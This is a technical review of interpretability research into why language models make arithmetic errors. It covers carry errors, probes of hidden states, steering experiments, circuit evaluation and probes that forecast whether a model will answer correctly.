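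Bie and colleagues studied much larger models, but looked only at their written answers. For sums of two numbers, they compared the first wrong digit with the total of the column to its right, including any carry into that column. Two combinations were much more common than any others: a digit one too high with a total of 9, and a digit one too low with a total of 10. They call these close carry errors. These errors occur when the carry potential Φ is between 0.9 and 1.1. With s = 0.05, the noise formula would put about 98% of carry errors in this range.

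Close carries also help to explain why longer sums are harder. About one column in five is a close carry, so a longer sum has more places to go wrong. If a model fails at each close carry independently with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, a model would get a 100-digit sum with 20 close carries right about 67% of the time. To test whether errors are independent, Bie and colleagues selected problems with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries a model got right before its first failure. The counts often matched the prediction closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models failed at the last close carry less often than the formula predicts.

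Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the numbers, as if one number had an extra zero at the end. The carry potential doesn't help predict these mistakes. For GPT-5, they seem to depend partly on tokenization. The model splits numbers into groups of three digits, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three.

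### Clusters and paths in the last layer

The noise formula treats the carry as a quantity that varies smoothly inside the network. Wen and colleagues looked for signs of this by plotting hidden states from the last layer with UMAP, which turns long vectors into points on a plane, keeping neighbouring vectors close together where possible.

The points formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write, as expected in the last layer, where the model picks its next token. Each cluster was divided into three parts according to the true carry. For example, a 3 from a column sum of 3 with no carry lay apart from a 3 from a column sum of 2 plus a carry of 1.

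States whose column sums end in the same digit also form a path through neighbouring clusters. If the column sum ends in 1, the path goes from the digit 1 (carry 0) to 2 (carry 1) to 3 (carry 2). Wen and colleagues call these paths iso-raw-sum trajectories. The carry potential rises smoothly along each path, so a state with a potential of 0.9 lies closer to the next cluster than one with a potential of 0.1.

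Most errors lie in the sparse stretches between clusters. On the path for column sums ending in 3, for example, the model wrote 5 instead of 4 in one case (Φ = 1.96) and 4 instead of 5 in another (Φ = 2.00). It answered correctly in cases where the state lay well inside its cluster (Φ = 1.62 and Φ = 2.36).

UMAP can distort distances, so Wen and colleagues checked the result in other ways. Another mapping method, t-SNE, showed the same clusters and paths. Principal component analysis showed only the digit clusters, but the two plotted directions captured just 18% of the variation. In the strongest check, they measured distances directly between the original vectors, which have 2,560 numbers each, and these also changed steadily with the carry potential.

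The exception is the step from 9 to 0, whose clusters lie too far apart for a continuous path. Wen and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for the model to slip from 9 to 0. The noise formula depends only on Φ, so under it a false carry should turn a 9 into a 0 as often as it turns a 4 into a 5. Counting these errors separately would show whether the layout of the clusters matters.

### Why the correctness probe reaches only 82%

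Wen and colleagues' correctness probe scored 82.4% on balanced data, while equally simple probes for the model's next digit, the column sum and the carry scored between 97% and 99%.

The layout of the clusters helps to explain the gap. Each digit has its own region, and wrong answers lie near the borders between regions, mixed with correct answers that were also borderline. A state just past the border between 4 and 5 produces a 5, which is correct if the true potential is 2.01 and wrong if it is 1.99. Wen and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains a gradient of ambiguity and no separate error flag.

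Another problem is that a simple probe can divide the space with only one flat boundary. Along each path, correct answers lie on both sides of a doubtful stretch, so no single boundary can separate right answers from wrong ones.

Even a more flexible probe would make mistakes if it could measure only the distance to the nearest border, and the noise formula gives a rough ceiling on its accuracy. With s = 0.05 and evenly spread potentials, the best possible cut-off would classify about 91% of a balanced test set correctly. With s = 0.12, the ceiling drops to about 82%, which happens to match the measured score. The higher noise level would also come closer to the number of sums that Qwen3-4B gets wrong.

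The carry probe was 96.8% accurate, while Qwen3-4B wrote only about 86% of digits correctly. This gap suggests that the hidden state contains more than a single noisy estimate. If it contained only that, a probe couldn't recover the true carry once the estimate had crossed into the range for a different carry, so it could hardly beat the model's own accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from differently selected data, but some information about the true carry seems to survive in states that lead to a wrong digit. A detector could use this information by comparing separate readings of the carry, the column sum and the output, but a single linear classifier would mostly miss it.

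### Looking only one digit ahead

Baeumel and colleagues explain carry errors without any noise. They propose that a model looks at the column immediately to the right and ignores everything beyond it. If t is the sum of that column, the ignored columns could add a carry of anything from 0 to a maximum, c_max, which is 1 for two addends and 2 for three. The rule therefore considers two possible carries:

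⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + c_max)/10⌋

If the smallest and largest possible carries are the same, the carry is certain. If they differ, the rule picks one at random and is wrong half the time. With two addends, they differ only when the digit sum t is 9. With three, they differ when t is 8, 9, 18 or 19, and the number of uncertain sums keeps growing as more addends are added.

To test the rule, Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 sums, each with two three-digit numbers, and checked how often two models wrote the correct hundreds digit:

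| Tens column | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Below 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Exactly 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |
| Exactly 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |

The models failed mainly where the rule predicts. When Baeumel and colleagues probed the hidden state that produces the hundreds digit, they could read the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, which suggests that the models make little use of the units at that stage. Llama-3-8B, which uses three-digit tokens, handled these sums well, but it showed the same weakness in six-digit sums when a carry had to pass through the column next to the token boundary.

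However, the rule underestimates accuracy when the tens add up to 9. It predicts 50%, but the models scored between 71% and 86%. They did so both with and without a carry from the units, so they must have used some information from the units rather than simply favouring one answer. The low probe score doesn't contradict this, since a model can roughly estimate whether the units produce a carry without computing the units digit.

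The noise formula comes closer to these results. With s = 0.05, taken from the longer sums, and otherwise random digits, it predicts errors in about 24% of the sums without a carry from the units and 32% of those with one. The measured rates were 14% to 29% without a carry and 19% to 23% with one.

In the published version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues describe the rule as an upper bound on performance, but their data don't fully support this. The rule allows 92.8% accuracy with three addends, yet Gemma-7B wrote the hundreds digit correctly 96.5% of the time when the prompt included one solved example. The 92.8% figure is itself too high, because it assumes that all column sums are equally likely. With random digits, the uncertain sums come up 20% of the time, and the rule would be right only 90% of the time.

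Other work also suggests that models can use digits more than one place away. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found that several attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) control the carry, each handling carries of a different length. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes small networks, trained only on arithmetic, that sort columns into those that certainly produce a carry, those that certainly don't, and those that are uncertain because their digits add up to 9. The networks then use the lower columns to settle the uncertain cases.

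Wen and colleagues also found the same error peaks near whole numbers in a partly trained version of these small networks, where continuous paths joined the digit clusters. In the fully trained version, the clusters were more isolated. The smooth carry estimate may therefore be a sign that a network has only partly learned its method.

The two explanations agree about many errors but differ in some cases. With three addends, for example, they give these chances of an error:

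| Sum of the next column | Carry potential Φ | One-digit lookahead | Noise formula, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.899 | 0% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.82 | 50% | less than 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.005 | 0% | 46% |

The top row is the twelve-digit sample. The next column adds up to 7, and the largest possible carry would only raise this to 9, so the lookahead rule predicts no error, yet the model made one. This counts against the rule, but a single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

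A model with limited lookahead could also produce the error peaks near whole numbers. Suppose a model reads the next column exactly and replaces everything further right with its average value. With three addends, the ignored columns contribute between 0 and 0.3 to the carry potential, with a standard deviation of 0.05. That standard deviation equals the noise level that Wen and colleagues fitted, so a rule with no randomness could produce almost the same curve. But this explanation fails for four and five addends, where the same calculation gives 0.058 and 0.065 and the fitted values are 0.12 and 0.25. A direct test would compare addition problems that have the same carry potential but different totals in the next column.

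### Multiplication

The noise formula fails for multiplication, at least in the models that Bolton and colleagues tested. Each column in multiplication adds products of digits, so carries can be much larger than in addition. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 81 + 81 = 162, plus a carry of 8 from the units, which makes 170. The carry into the hundreds is 17, compared with a maximum of 2 in a sum of three numbers.

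Bolton and colleagues fitted the formula to Qwen3.5-2B's answers to all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. The best fit had s = 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, which means its squared error was 2.74 times that of a flat line at the average error rate. The best fit can be worse than a flat line because s controls both the height and width of the peaks, so the curve can't flatten out at the average. The errors were spread across all carry potentials instead of clustering near whole numbers.

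The wrong digits also differed from those in the long sums of Wen and colleagues, where 93% of errors were off by one. Across the full set of products, Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and at most 7.3% of these errors can be off by one. This is because an off-by-one error always changes a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even), and 92.7% of the wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit. Random wrong digits would match in 44.4% of cases, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity.

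Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model keeps track of whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than of the digit itself. They studied only written answers, so whether the hidden states show this is an open question. The effect also varies a lot between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 61% |
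| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 29% |

Carries still seem to matter in multiplication. Accuracy generally fell as more columns produced a carry. Of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one. Only the largest products reach those columns, so these percentages are less certain.

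Bolton and colleagues tested different models from Wen and colleagues and gave them no addition problems, so it's hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from the operation and how much from the models. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a network from scratch, and its results show that multiplication doesn't have to produce parity errors. The network has only 4.8 million parameters and was trained only on products of two four-digit numbers. With a space between the digits, it got 89% of products right in the best of three training runs, compared with 1% in a single run without spaces.

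The spaces give the network a separate position at which to prepare each digit. Satariyan and colleagues found that the hidden states at these positions formed a ring, and that the carry, which could be as large as 30, increased around it. The remaining errors were almost always off by one and were concentrated in the middle digits of the answer, where the most digit products add up and the carries are largest. The network may have got the carry wrong by one. It also arranges the digits in a circle, so a small error in a digit's position on that circle would have the same effect.

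Satariyan and colleagues argue that large language models do arithmetic with a collection of shortcuts because their training never required them to learn a systematic carry. If the models in Bolton and colleagues' study multiply with such shortcuts, they may have no carry estimate that noise could disturb, in which case the formula would not describe their errors.

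## Which stage of the computation goes wrong

Suppose a model adds 263 and 388 and starts its answer with 5 instead of 6. It may have misread 388 as 288, added 2 and 3 to get 4, or missed the carry from the tens. It may also have computed both the 5 and the carry but not added them, or computed the 6 but still given the token for 5 a slightly higher score. All these faults produce the same written digit, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one occurred.

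Carrying is the most likely source of error when small open models compute long sums. The best evidence is the pattern of the errors, and the probe results add less support than they seem to. In other tasks, errors appear to arise at different stages.

### Misread numbers

A model first looks up each token's embedding, the vector stored for that token before any layer changes it. If the embedding of a number such as 388 is imprecise, every later step uses imprecise input. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested how precise these embeddings are in three families of open models that have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. They trained a probe to read a number from its embedding, assuming that each number has its own position on many waves of different lengths, much as the hands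 of a clock together show the time. They then tested the probe on numbers missing from its training data, and in most of the models it identified nearly all of them correctly.

The researchers then asked models to add numbers below 500 and subtract numbers below 1,000. They counted how many of the wrong answers involved an operand that the probe had misread:

| Model | Additions wrong | Of these, with a misread operand | Subtractions wrong | Of these, with a misread operand |
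|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0% |

These shares are hard to interpret without a baseline, because the probe also misreads operands when the model answers correctly. The more often the probe misreads numbers, the more errors will include a misread operand by chance, and the shares tend to be higher in models that the probe read less accurately.

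For Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only the number 4 can be an operand in the additions. About 0.4% of the possible additions include a 4, but 4.6% of the errors do, so the model must have got roughly 30% of those sums wrong. In subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 can all appear, but they occur in about 0.6% of the problems and only 0.4% of the errors, so there is no sign that they made errors more likely. The high error rate for additions with a 4 may be due to 4 having one digit while most of the other numbers have three. Comparing it with the error rates for 3 and 5, which the probe read correctly, would help to test this.

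Kadlčík and colleagues also tested causation by adjusting the embeddings of the four misread numbers until the probe could read them, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For problems with one of these numbers as an operand or the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplication. So imprecise embeddings cause some errors. But the test covered only four numbers in one small model, and 13.0% is still about five times the model's overall error rate in addition, so most of the errors with these numbers probably have another cause. A clear wave pattern in the embeddings isn't essential for accurate addition either, since OLMo 2 32B's embeddings show little of it and the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong.

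A model could also lose precision later, while it builds the result. To study this, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* uses a probe that gives each number n from 0 to 999 a score:

score(n) = Σⱼ zⱼ · aⱼ · sin(φⱼ + fⱼ · n)

Here each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the hidden state, and aⱼ, φⱼ and fⱼ are the height, offset and frequency of wave j. Training sets the weights and the waves, and the probe outputs the number with the highest score. Probes trained to read the correct result in Llama 3.2 3B did worse on problems the model got wrong. The researchers suggest that the model's accuracy may depend on how closely its hidden states follow the wave pattern.

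A simpler explanation is that the hidden state represents a wrong answer precisely. If the correct answer is 381 but the model's answer is 371, its hidden state could represent 371 with perfect waves, and a probe trained to find 381 would still fail. A better test of precision would be whether the probe can read the model's wrong answers as clearly as its right ones.

When a model answered wrongly, the same researchers also steered it by moving its hidden state part of the way towards a vector that the probe reads as the correct answer. Depending on the model and layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. The model's output therefore depends on the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. However, the researchers supplied the correct answer themselves, so the result doesn't show that an imprecise wave caused the original mistake. Steering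 would have the same effect if the model had precisely represented the wrong number, such as 371 instead of 381.

### Digits in the wrong columns

A model may represent every digit correctly and still add the wrong digits together. This seems to happen in the misalignment errors that Bie and colleagues found in much larger models. They counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum that results from shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. For 555555 + 123456, for example, 5679006 would count because it is the sum of 5555550 and 123456.

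Misalignment errors were nearly as common as errors in close carries. Across the models Bie and colleagues tested, 8,081 wrong answers fitted only misalignment, 9,347 fitted only a close carry error, and 543 fitted both. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one. Bie and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of digits in each token, which would mean that the models tend to shift numbers by a whole token.

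If misaligned numbers cause the error, the model goes wrong when it fetches the digits, before it adds any column. A probe for the carry might miss this error, because the model could still handle the carries correctly for the misaligned numbers. Bie and colleagues studied only written answers, so it's unclear what a misaligned sum looks like in the hidden states.

### Column sum or carry

The most direct comparison of the column sum and the carry comes from Wen and colleagues. They trained two probes on the last layer of Qwen3-4B. One reads the last digit of the column sum, and the other estimates the carry potential, which they round down to get the carry. Adding the two readings and keeping the last digit gives a rebuilt digit. The researchers then replaced one reading at a time with the true value. The table shows how often the rebuilt digit was correct:

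| Column sum | Carry | All digits | Digits the model got wrong | Digits the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the probe | From the probe | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| From the probe | True value | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True value | From the probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Supplying the true carry helps more than supplying the true column sum, so Wen and colleagues conclude that the noisy carry is the main bottleneck. This conclusion fits their noisy quantization model, but the comparison supports it less strongly than it appears to.

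When the researchers supply the true carry from outside the model, the rebuilt digit is right exactly when the column-sum probe is right, so the 96.0% is just that probe's accuracy. Likewise, the 90.5% is just the accuracy of the carry probe. Multiplying the two gives 86.9%, almost exactly the score with both probes, so the probes' mistakes must be nearly independent. The experiment shows that the column sum is easier to read from the last layer than the carry, but not that Qwen3-4B would write 96% of its digits correctly if it had the right carry. To test that, the researchers would have to put the true carry into the hidden state and let the model finish.

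The gap also comes mostly from the wrong place. On the digits that Qwen3-4B got wrong, the column-sum probe was right 69.3% of the time and the carry probe 65.4%, which is a small difference. Since only about 14% of the digits are wrong, they account for about half a percentage point of the 5.5-point gap. The rest comes from digits that the model got right, where there is no error to explain. (The figures for the column-sum probe are also slightly inconsistent, since its scores on right and wrong digits imply an overall accuracy of about 95%.)

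The choice of probe may explain part of the gap. Estimating the carry potential and rounding it down gave the right carry 92.1% of the time on balanced data at the fifth digit. A probe that chose directly between carries of 0, 1 and 2 was right 96.8% of the time, much closer to the column-sum probe's 98.6%. If Wen and colleagues had used the direct probe to rebuild digits, the carry might have looked like much less of a bottleneck.

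The pattern of errors is better evidence that the carry is at fault. Qwen3-4B's errors cluster where the columns to the right bring the carry potential close to a whole number, and most are off by one. Both are what a faulty carry would produce. If the model often got a column sum such as 8 + 6 + 7 wrong, it should do so regardless of the columns to the right.

Some errors seem to start with the column sum. Wen and colleagues used a probe to separate errors where the column sum was still readable from errors where it wasn't. In the last layer, the first group lay close to the borders between neighbouring digits, as expected for carry errors. The others were scattered over more distant regions and followed no clear path. The size of this second group is hard to determine. The larger probe that read exact column sums was 89% accurate on a balanced test set at the fifth digit. Even if all its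 mistakes were on digits that the model got wrong, it would still have recovered the column sum for about 79% of those digits. The remaining 21% could be faulty column sums or failures of the probe.

The argument that errors come from the carry doesn't extend to multiplication. Bolton and colleagues found parity-preserving multiplication errors in small Qwen models, and a carry that is wrong by one can't explain them.

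### When each quantity becomes readable

The order in which quantities become readable may show how the model does the calculation, and perhaps where it fails. But in Qwen3-4B, the column sum and the answer digit become readable together, at layer 24 of 36. Up to layer 23, the hidden states form ten large groups according to the digit the model has just written. At layer 24, these groups merge into a single oval cloud, which then separates into the paths that Wen and colleagues describe in the last layer.

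They also separately probed each layer's attention block, which fetches information from other tokens, and its feed-forward block, which does further computation. Probe accuracy for the carry rose in sharper steps in the attention blocks, and the feed-forward blocks mostly followed. This makes sense, since the carry depends on digits at other positions. The pattern suggests that the attention blocks around layer 24 are a good place to look for the origin of carry errors. But the accuracy curves combine right and wrong answers, so they show where the carry normally becomes readable, which may not be where it goes wrong.

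Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, describes a clearer sequence in Llama 3 8B. The study reads the hidden state at the last token before the answer, at every layer, and divides the computation into four stages:

1. The model represents the form of the problem. A probe can tell whether the larger number comes first, the smaller number comes first, or the two are equal. For two-digit numbers, its accuracy peaks around layer 10.
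2. The carries become readable. Probe accuracy starts to climb at about layer 14 and is close to its maximum by layer 19. The approximate size of the total, to within ten, becomes readable between layers 16 and 19.
3. The separate digits of the result become readable. Their scores level off after about layer 28.
4. The correct token takes first place. In 1,000 three-digit sums, this first happened somewhere between layers 23 and 32, most often at layer 29.

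The last two stages overlap a lot. By layer 28, the correct token ranked first in more than half of the sums, although the probes for single digits had barely levelled off. Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it may not need to work out the digits separately.

A comparison shows how much the order depends on the model and the task:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 36 |
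| Main task | Two three-digit numbers | Three ten-digit numbers |
| Digits per token | Up to three | One |
| Carry | Readable by layer 19 | Unsteady at first, peaks with the other quantities |
| Digits of the answer | Level off after layer 28 | Jump at layer 24 |
| Correct token in first place | From layer 23 | Mostly from layer 30 |

In Llama, the carries are readable about nine layers before the digits. An error that starts with the carry should therefore be detectable in the middle of the network, which would leave time to act on it. In Qwen, it would not be detectable until layer 24. Yan reports that the stages came in largely the same order in other models of similar size, but at somewhat different depths.

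Other work supports the importance of Llama's middle layers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers, including in questions about days and months. Some of these neurons work with remainders after division by 2, and others after division by 5. Yan studied an earlier version of this model, and layer 18 falls within the range where the size of the total becomes readable.

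This division of work might explain the parity errors in multiplication. The two remainders together determine a number's last digit. For example, 7 is the only digit that leaves 1 after division by 2 and 2 after division by 5. If a model got the remainder for 5 wrong and the remainder for 2 right, it would write a wrong digit with the right parity, as Qwen3.5-2B usually does in the tens column. This is only a guess, since the neurons come from a different model that was doing addition.

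Both layer-by-layer studies rely on decoding, so they can't show that the model uses the information the probes decode. Yan acknowledges this and leaves causal tests to future work. Yan also doesn't compare sums the model got right with sums it got wrong. If the two groups looked the same up to layer 16 and then differed, that would narrow down where errors begin. A stronger test would be to copy the output of a single attention block from a correct sum into a similar sum that goes wrong, and see whether this corrects the wrong digit.

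### From the parts to the written digit

Combining the outputs of Wen and colleagues' two probes gave the correct digit in 42.3% of the cases that Qwen3-4B got wrong. Taken at face value, this means the model had both the column sum and the carry in those cases but failed to combine them.

But a probe may find the right carry even if the model hasn't computed it. Most errors lie close to the border with the correct digit, so a probe that has learned to recognize this region could predict the digit across the border instead. This would often be right even if the model had only a vague estimate of the carry. The rebuilt digits therefore don't show whether the model failed to combine the parts or estimated one of them poorly.

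Wen and colleagues' steering test acts on the same borderline states. They took sums whose column sum ends in 3, so that the correct digit is 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. They averaged the last-layer hidden states for each of these two cases and computed the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ₅ − μ₄) / |μ₅ − μ₄|

h′ = h + αv

Here μ₄ and μ₅ are the two averages, h is the original hidden state, and α is the size of the push. A positive α pushes the state towards the higher carry. The published results cover four examples:

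| Correct digit | Digit the model wrote | Carry potential Φ | Push that changes the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |

The two errors needed smaller pushes than the two correct answers, as the noisy quantization model predicts.

This is a causal result, but steering at the last layer can't show where an error started, because the hidden state already contains any fault from an earlier layer. The direction also may not represent the carry. The averages come from sums in which the model writes 4 and sums in which it writes 5, so moving from one to the other should raise the score of 5 relative to 4 whatever the reason for the difference. And a state in which the two scores are nearly equal will always need a smaller push to change the digit. The vector would be much more likely to represent a higher carry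 if it also turned an 8 into a 9 when the column sum ends in 7.

The last possibility is that the model computes the correct answer and then loses it or fails to write it. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* gives some evidence of this in Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers checked whether a probe at any layer could read the true result:

| Operation | Model's accuracy | True result readable when the model was wrong | True result readable when the model was right |
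|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% | almost 100% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% | 73.9% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% |

This test is generous, because a probe has to succeed only once, at any layer, but the operations still differed. In multiplication, the correct result was much less readable when the model was wrong, which suggests that the model often hadn't computed it. In division, the correct result was equally readable whether the model was right or wrong, so those errors look more like failures to write an answer the model already had.

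The researchers also identified layers after which a probe could no longer read a result it could read one layer earlier. In division, this happened at layer 5 in more than 10% of cases. They then removed the three worst layers for each operation, one at a time. In multiplication, only one of the three removals helped, raising accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%. In division, all three helped, each eliminating between 27% and 64% of the errors, which would raise accuracy from about 6% to between 31% and 66%.

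Removing a layer is unlikely to give a model the ability to divide, so the model probably had it already. The layer may have steered the model towards a different kind of answer, such as a decimal or a word, though the reported figures can't confirm this. The researchers caution that very few correct results can be read from the early layers, which limits how widely the method applies. Long addition seems different, because Qwen3-4B's mistakes depend strongly on the carry potential.

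### Circuits that reproduce the successes but miss the errors

Another way to locate a fault is to find the model's circuit for a task, the small set of components and connections that account for most of its performance on that task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by replacing all activations outside it with activations from other inputs, or with averages, and checking whether the model still gives the same answers. With a complete circuit for addition, they could in principle trace a wrong digit to its source.

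This only works if the circuit also makes the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often circuits gave the same answer as the full model, separately for the model's right and wrong answers. When the model was wrong, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer to count as a match.

Their arithmetic test used subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 17,424 problems, 849 of which the model got wrong, to search for circuits, then tested the circuits on another 1,000 problems, with 56 errors. The result was 0.0036 on a standard measure of how far the circuits' average score differs from the model's, where 0 is perfect. This was by far the best result among the six combinations of model and task in that part of the study.

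Such a score is weak evidence about the errors, because a circuit that answered all 1,000 problems correctly would still agree with the model on 94.4% of them while reproducing none of its mistakes. Agreement on the errors alone is also hard to measure, because there are only 56. If a circuit reproduced half of them, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points in either direction. Zhang and colleagues left out addition because the model made only seven errors on it.

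The clearest results come from a language task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given a text such as "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model should continue with "Sara". The researchers tested four circuits, replacing everything outside each one with averages. The circuits matched the model on 97% to 99% of its correct answers but only 11% to 42% of its errors. In a task about Python code, however, one circuit matched the model about equally often on errors (69%) and correct answers (66%).

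Some of the gap arises because errors tend to be close calls, which a small change can tip either way. In several tests on science questions, the gap shrank when the researchers compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. They couldn't make this comparison properly for subtraction, because only 20 of the 56 errors had a suitable match. In GPT-2, however, the gap remained.

The circuit failed to reproduce many of GPT-2's errors partly because it left out components that contributed to them. Adding attention outputs at 63 combinations of component and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With these additions, the circuit reproduced 137 more errors. In 107 of them, it returned to the correct name when the researchers replaced the information about the object, such as the bone, with information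 about a snack. The object had therefore influenced the choice of name, although it has no bearing on who receives it.

Arithmetic circuits may have the same limitation. The addition neurons in layer 18 could explain how Llama gets one sum right without explaining why it gets another wrong. The attention heads that Wang, Chen and colleagues linked to carries are a natural place to look for the cause of carry errors, but a component that normally plays no part in addition could also cause an error by interfering with a close carry. In that case, every step of the known circuit could work as usual and the model would still write the wrong digit.

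## Forecasts made from the question alone, and the part played by difficulty

Probes can often predict whether a language model will answer correctly as soon as the model has read the question. But a forecaster that knew only that models get 531 × 955 wrong more often than 5 + 2 would also beat guessing, without any access to the model. When researchers control for difficulty, early forecasts lose much of their apparent advantage. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent check for arithmetic.

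### Forecasts from the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model then answered once, always choosing the likeliest token. The probe compares the average hidden state for questions the model got right, μ_right, with the average for those it got wrong, μ_wrong:

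w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Here h is the hidden state for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score predicts a right answer. The researchers trained the probe on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to five other sets:

| Questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.734 to 0.826 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732 to 0.880 |
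| Birth years of notable people | 0.680 to 0.825 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586 to 0.770 |
| Plain arithmetic, such as "What is 5 plus 2?" | 0.782 to 0.858 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499 to 0.601 |

The paper's conclusion that the signal doesn't carry over to mathematical reasoning is true only of the word problems. On plain arithmetic, the probe scored higher than on trivia in five of the six models. The examples in the word-problem prompt gave answers without working, and the models got only 11% to 44% of the problems right. Training the probe on word problems instead of trivia raised its accuracy from about 50% to between 65% and 67%, so the trivia training explains part of the failure, but even the specialised probe was weak.

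The arithmetic result is less impressive than it looks, because the questions mix addition, subtraction and multiplication. Suppose each operation makes up a third of the set, and a model gets every sum and difference right but only half of the products. A probe that only recognised the word "times" would have an AUROC of 0.90.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with classifiers that saw only the text of the question. On trivia, the text classifiers did better than the probe in five of the six models. On arithmetic they scored between 0.34 and 0.53, but like the probe they had been trained only on trivia, so the comparison doesn't test text classifiers trained on arithmetic. The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. This worked poorly on arithmetic in five models, but in Llama 3.3 70B it scored 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

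Some models occasionally answered "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. Questions that got this reply had lower probe scores than questions the model attempted and got wrong, so the researchers suggest that the probe measures something like confidence. However, the lower scores are partly a result of the training, which counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Retraining the probe without those replies would show how much of the difference remains.

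### Hard for people and hard for the model

A question can be hard for people without being hard for a model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, separated the two with about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty rating based on students' results. To measure difficulty for the model, they sampled several answers to each problem (50 from small Qwen models, five from the larger GPT-OSS-20B) and counted how many were right. They then compared probes on the hidden state before the answer with predictors that used only the words or the length of the question. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means that a predictor puts the problems in exactly the right order and 0 means no relation:

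| Predictor uses | Difficulty for students | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state (linear probe) | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Words of the question | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Length of the question | 0.15 | 0.19 to 0.30 |

How hard students find a problem can be predicted fairly well from its wording alone, but how often the model solves it is harder to predict this way. Predictions from the hidden state are more accurate for both, so it seems to contain some information about the model's own chances of success. But a probe doesn't always beat a simple baseline. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on other maths problems, question length alone had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe.

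The linear probe's forecasts also got worse when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A longer chain of thought also gives the outcome more chances to change after the forecast.

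### Forecasts as the working proceeds

A forecast should improve once the model starts its working if the outcome depends partly on that working. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 750 easy and 750 hard competition problems. A probe used the last layer's hidden states at ten points, from 4 to 512 tokens into the working, to predict whether the final answer would be right.

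After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.84. It stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first hundred tokens and later declined. David attributes the decline to a change in the sample. Easy problems finish early, so only 566 of the 1,500 remained at 512 tokens, most of them hard.

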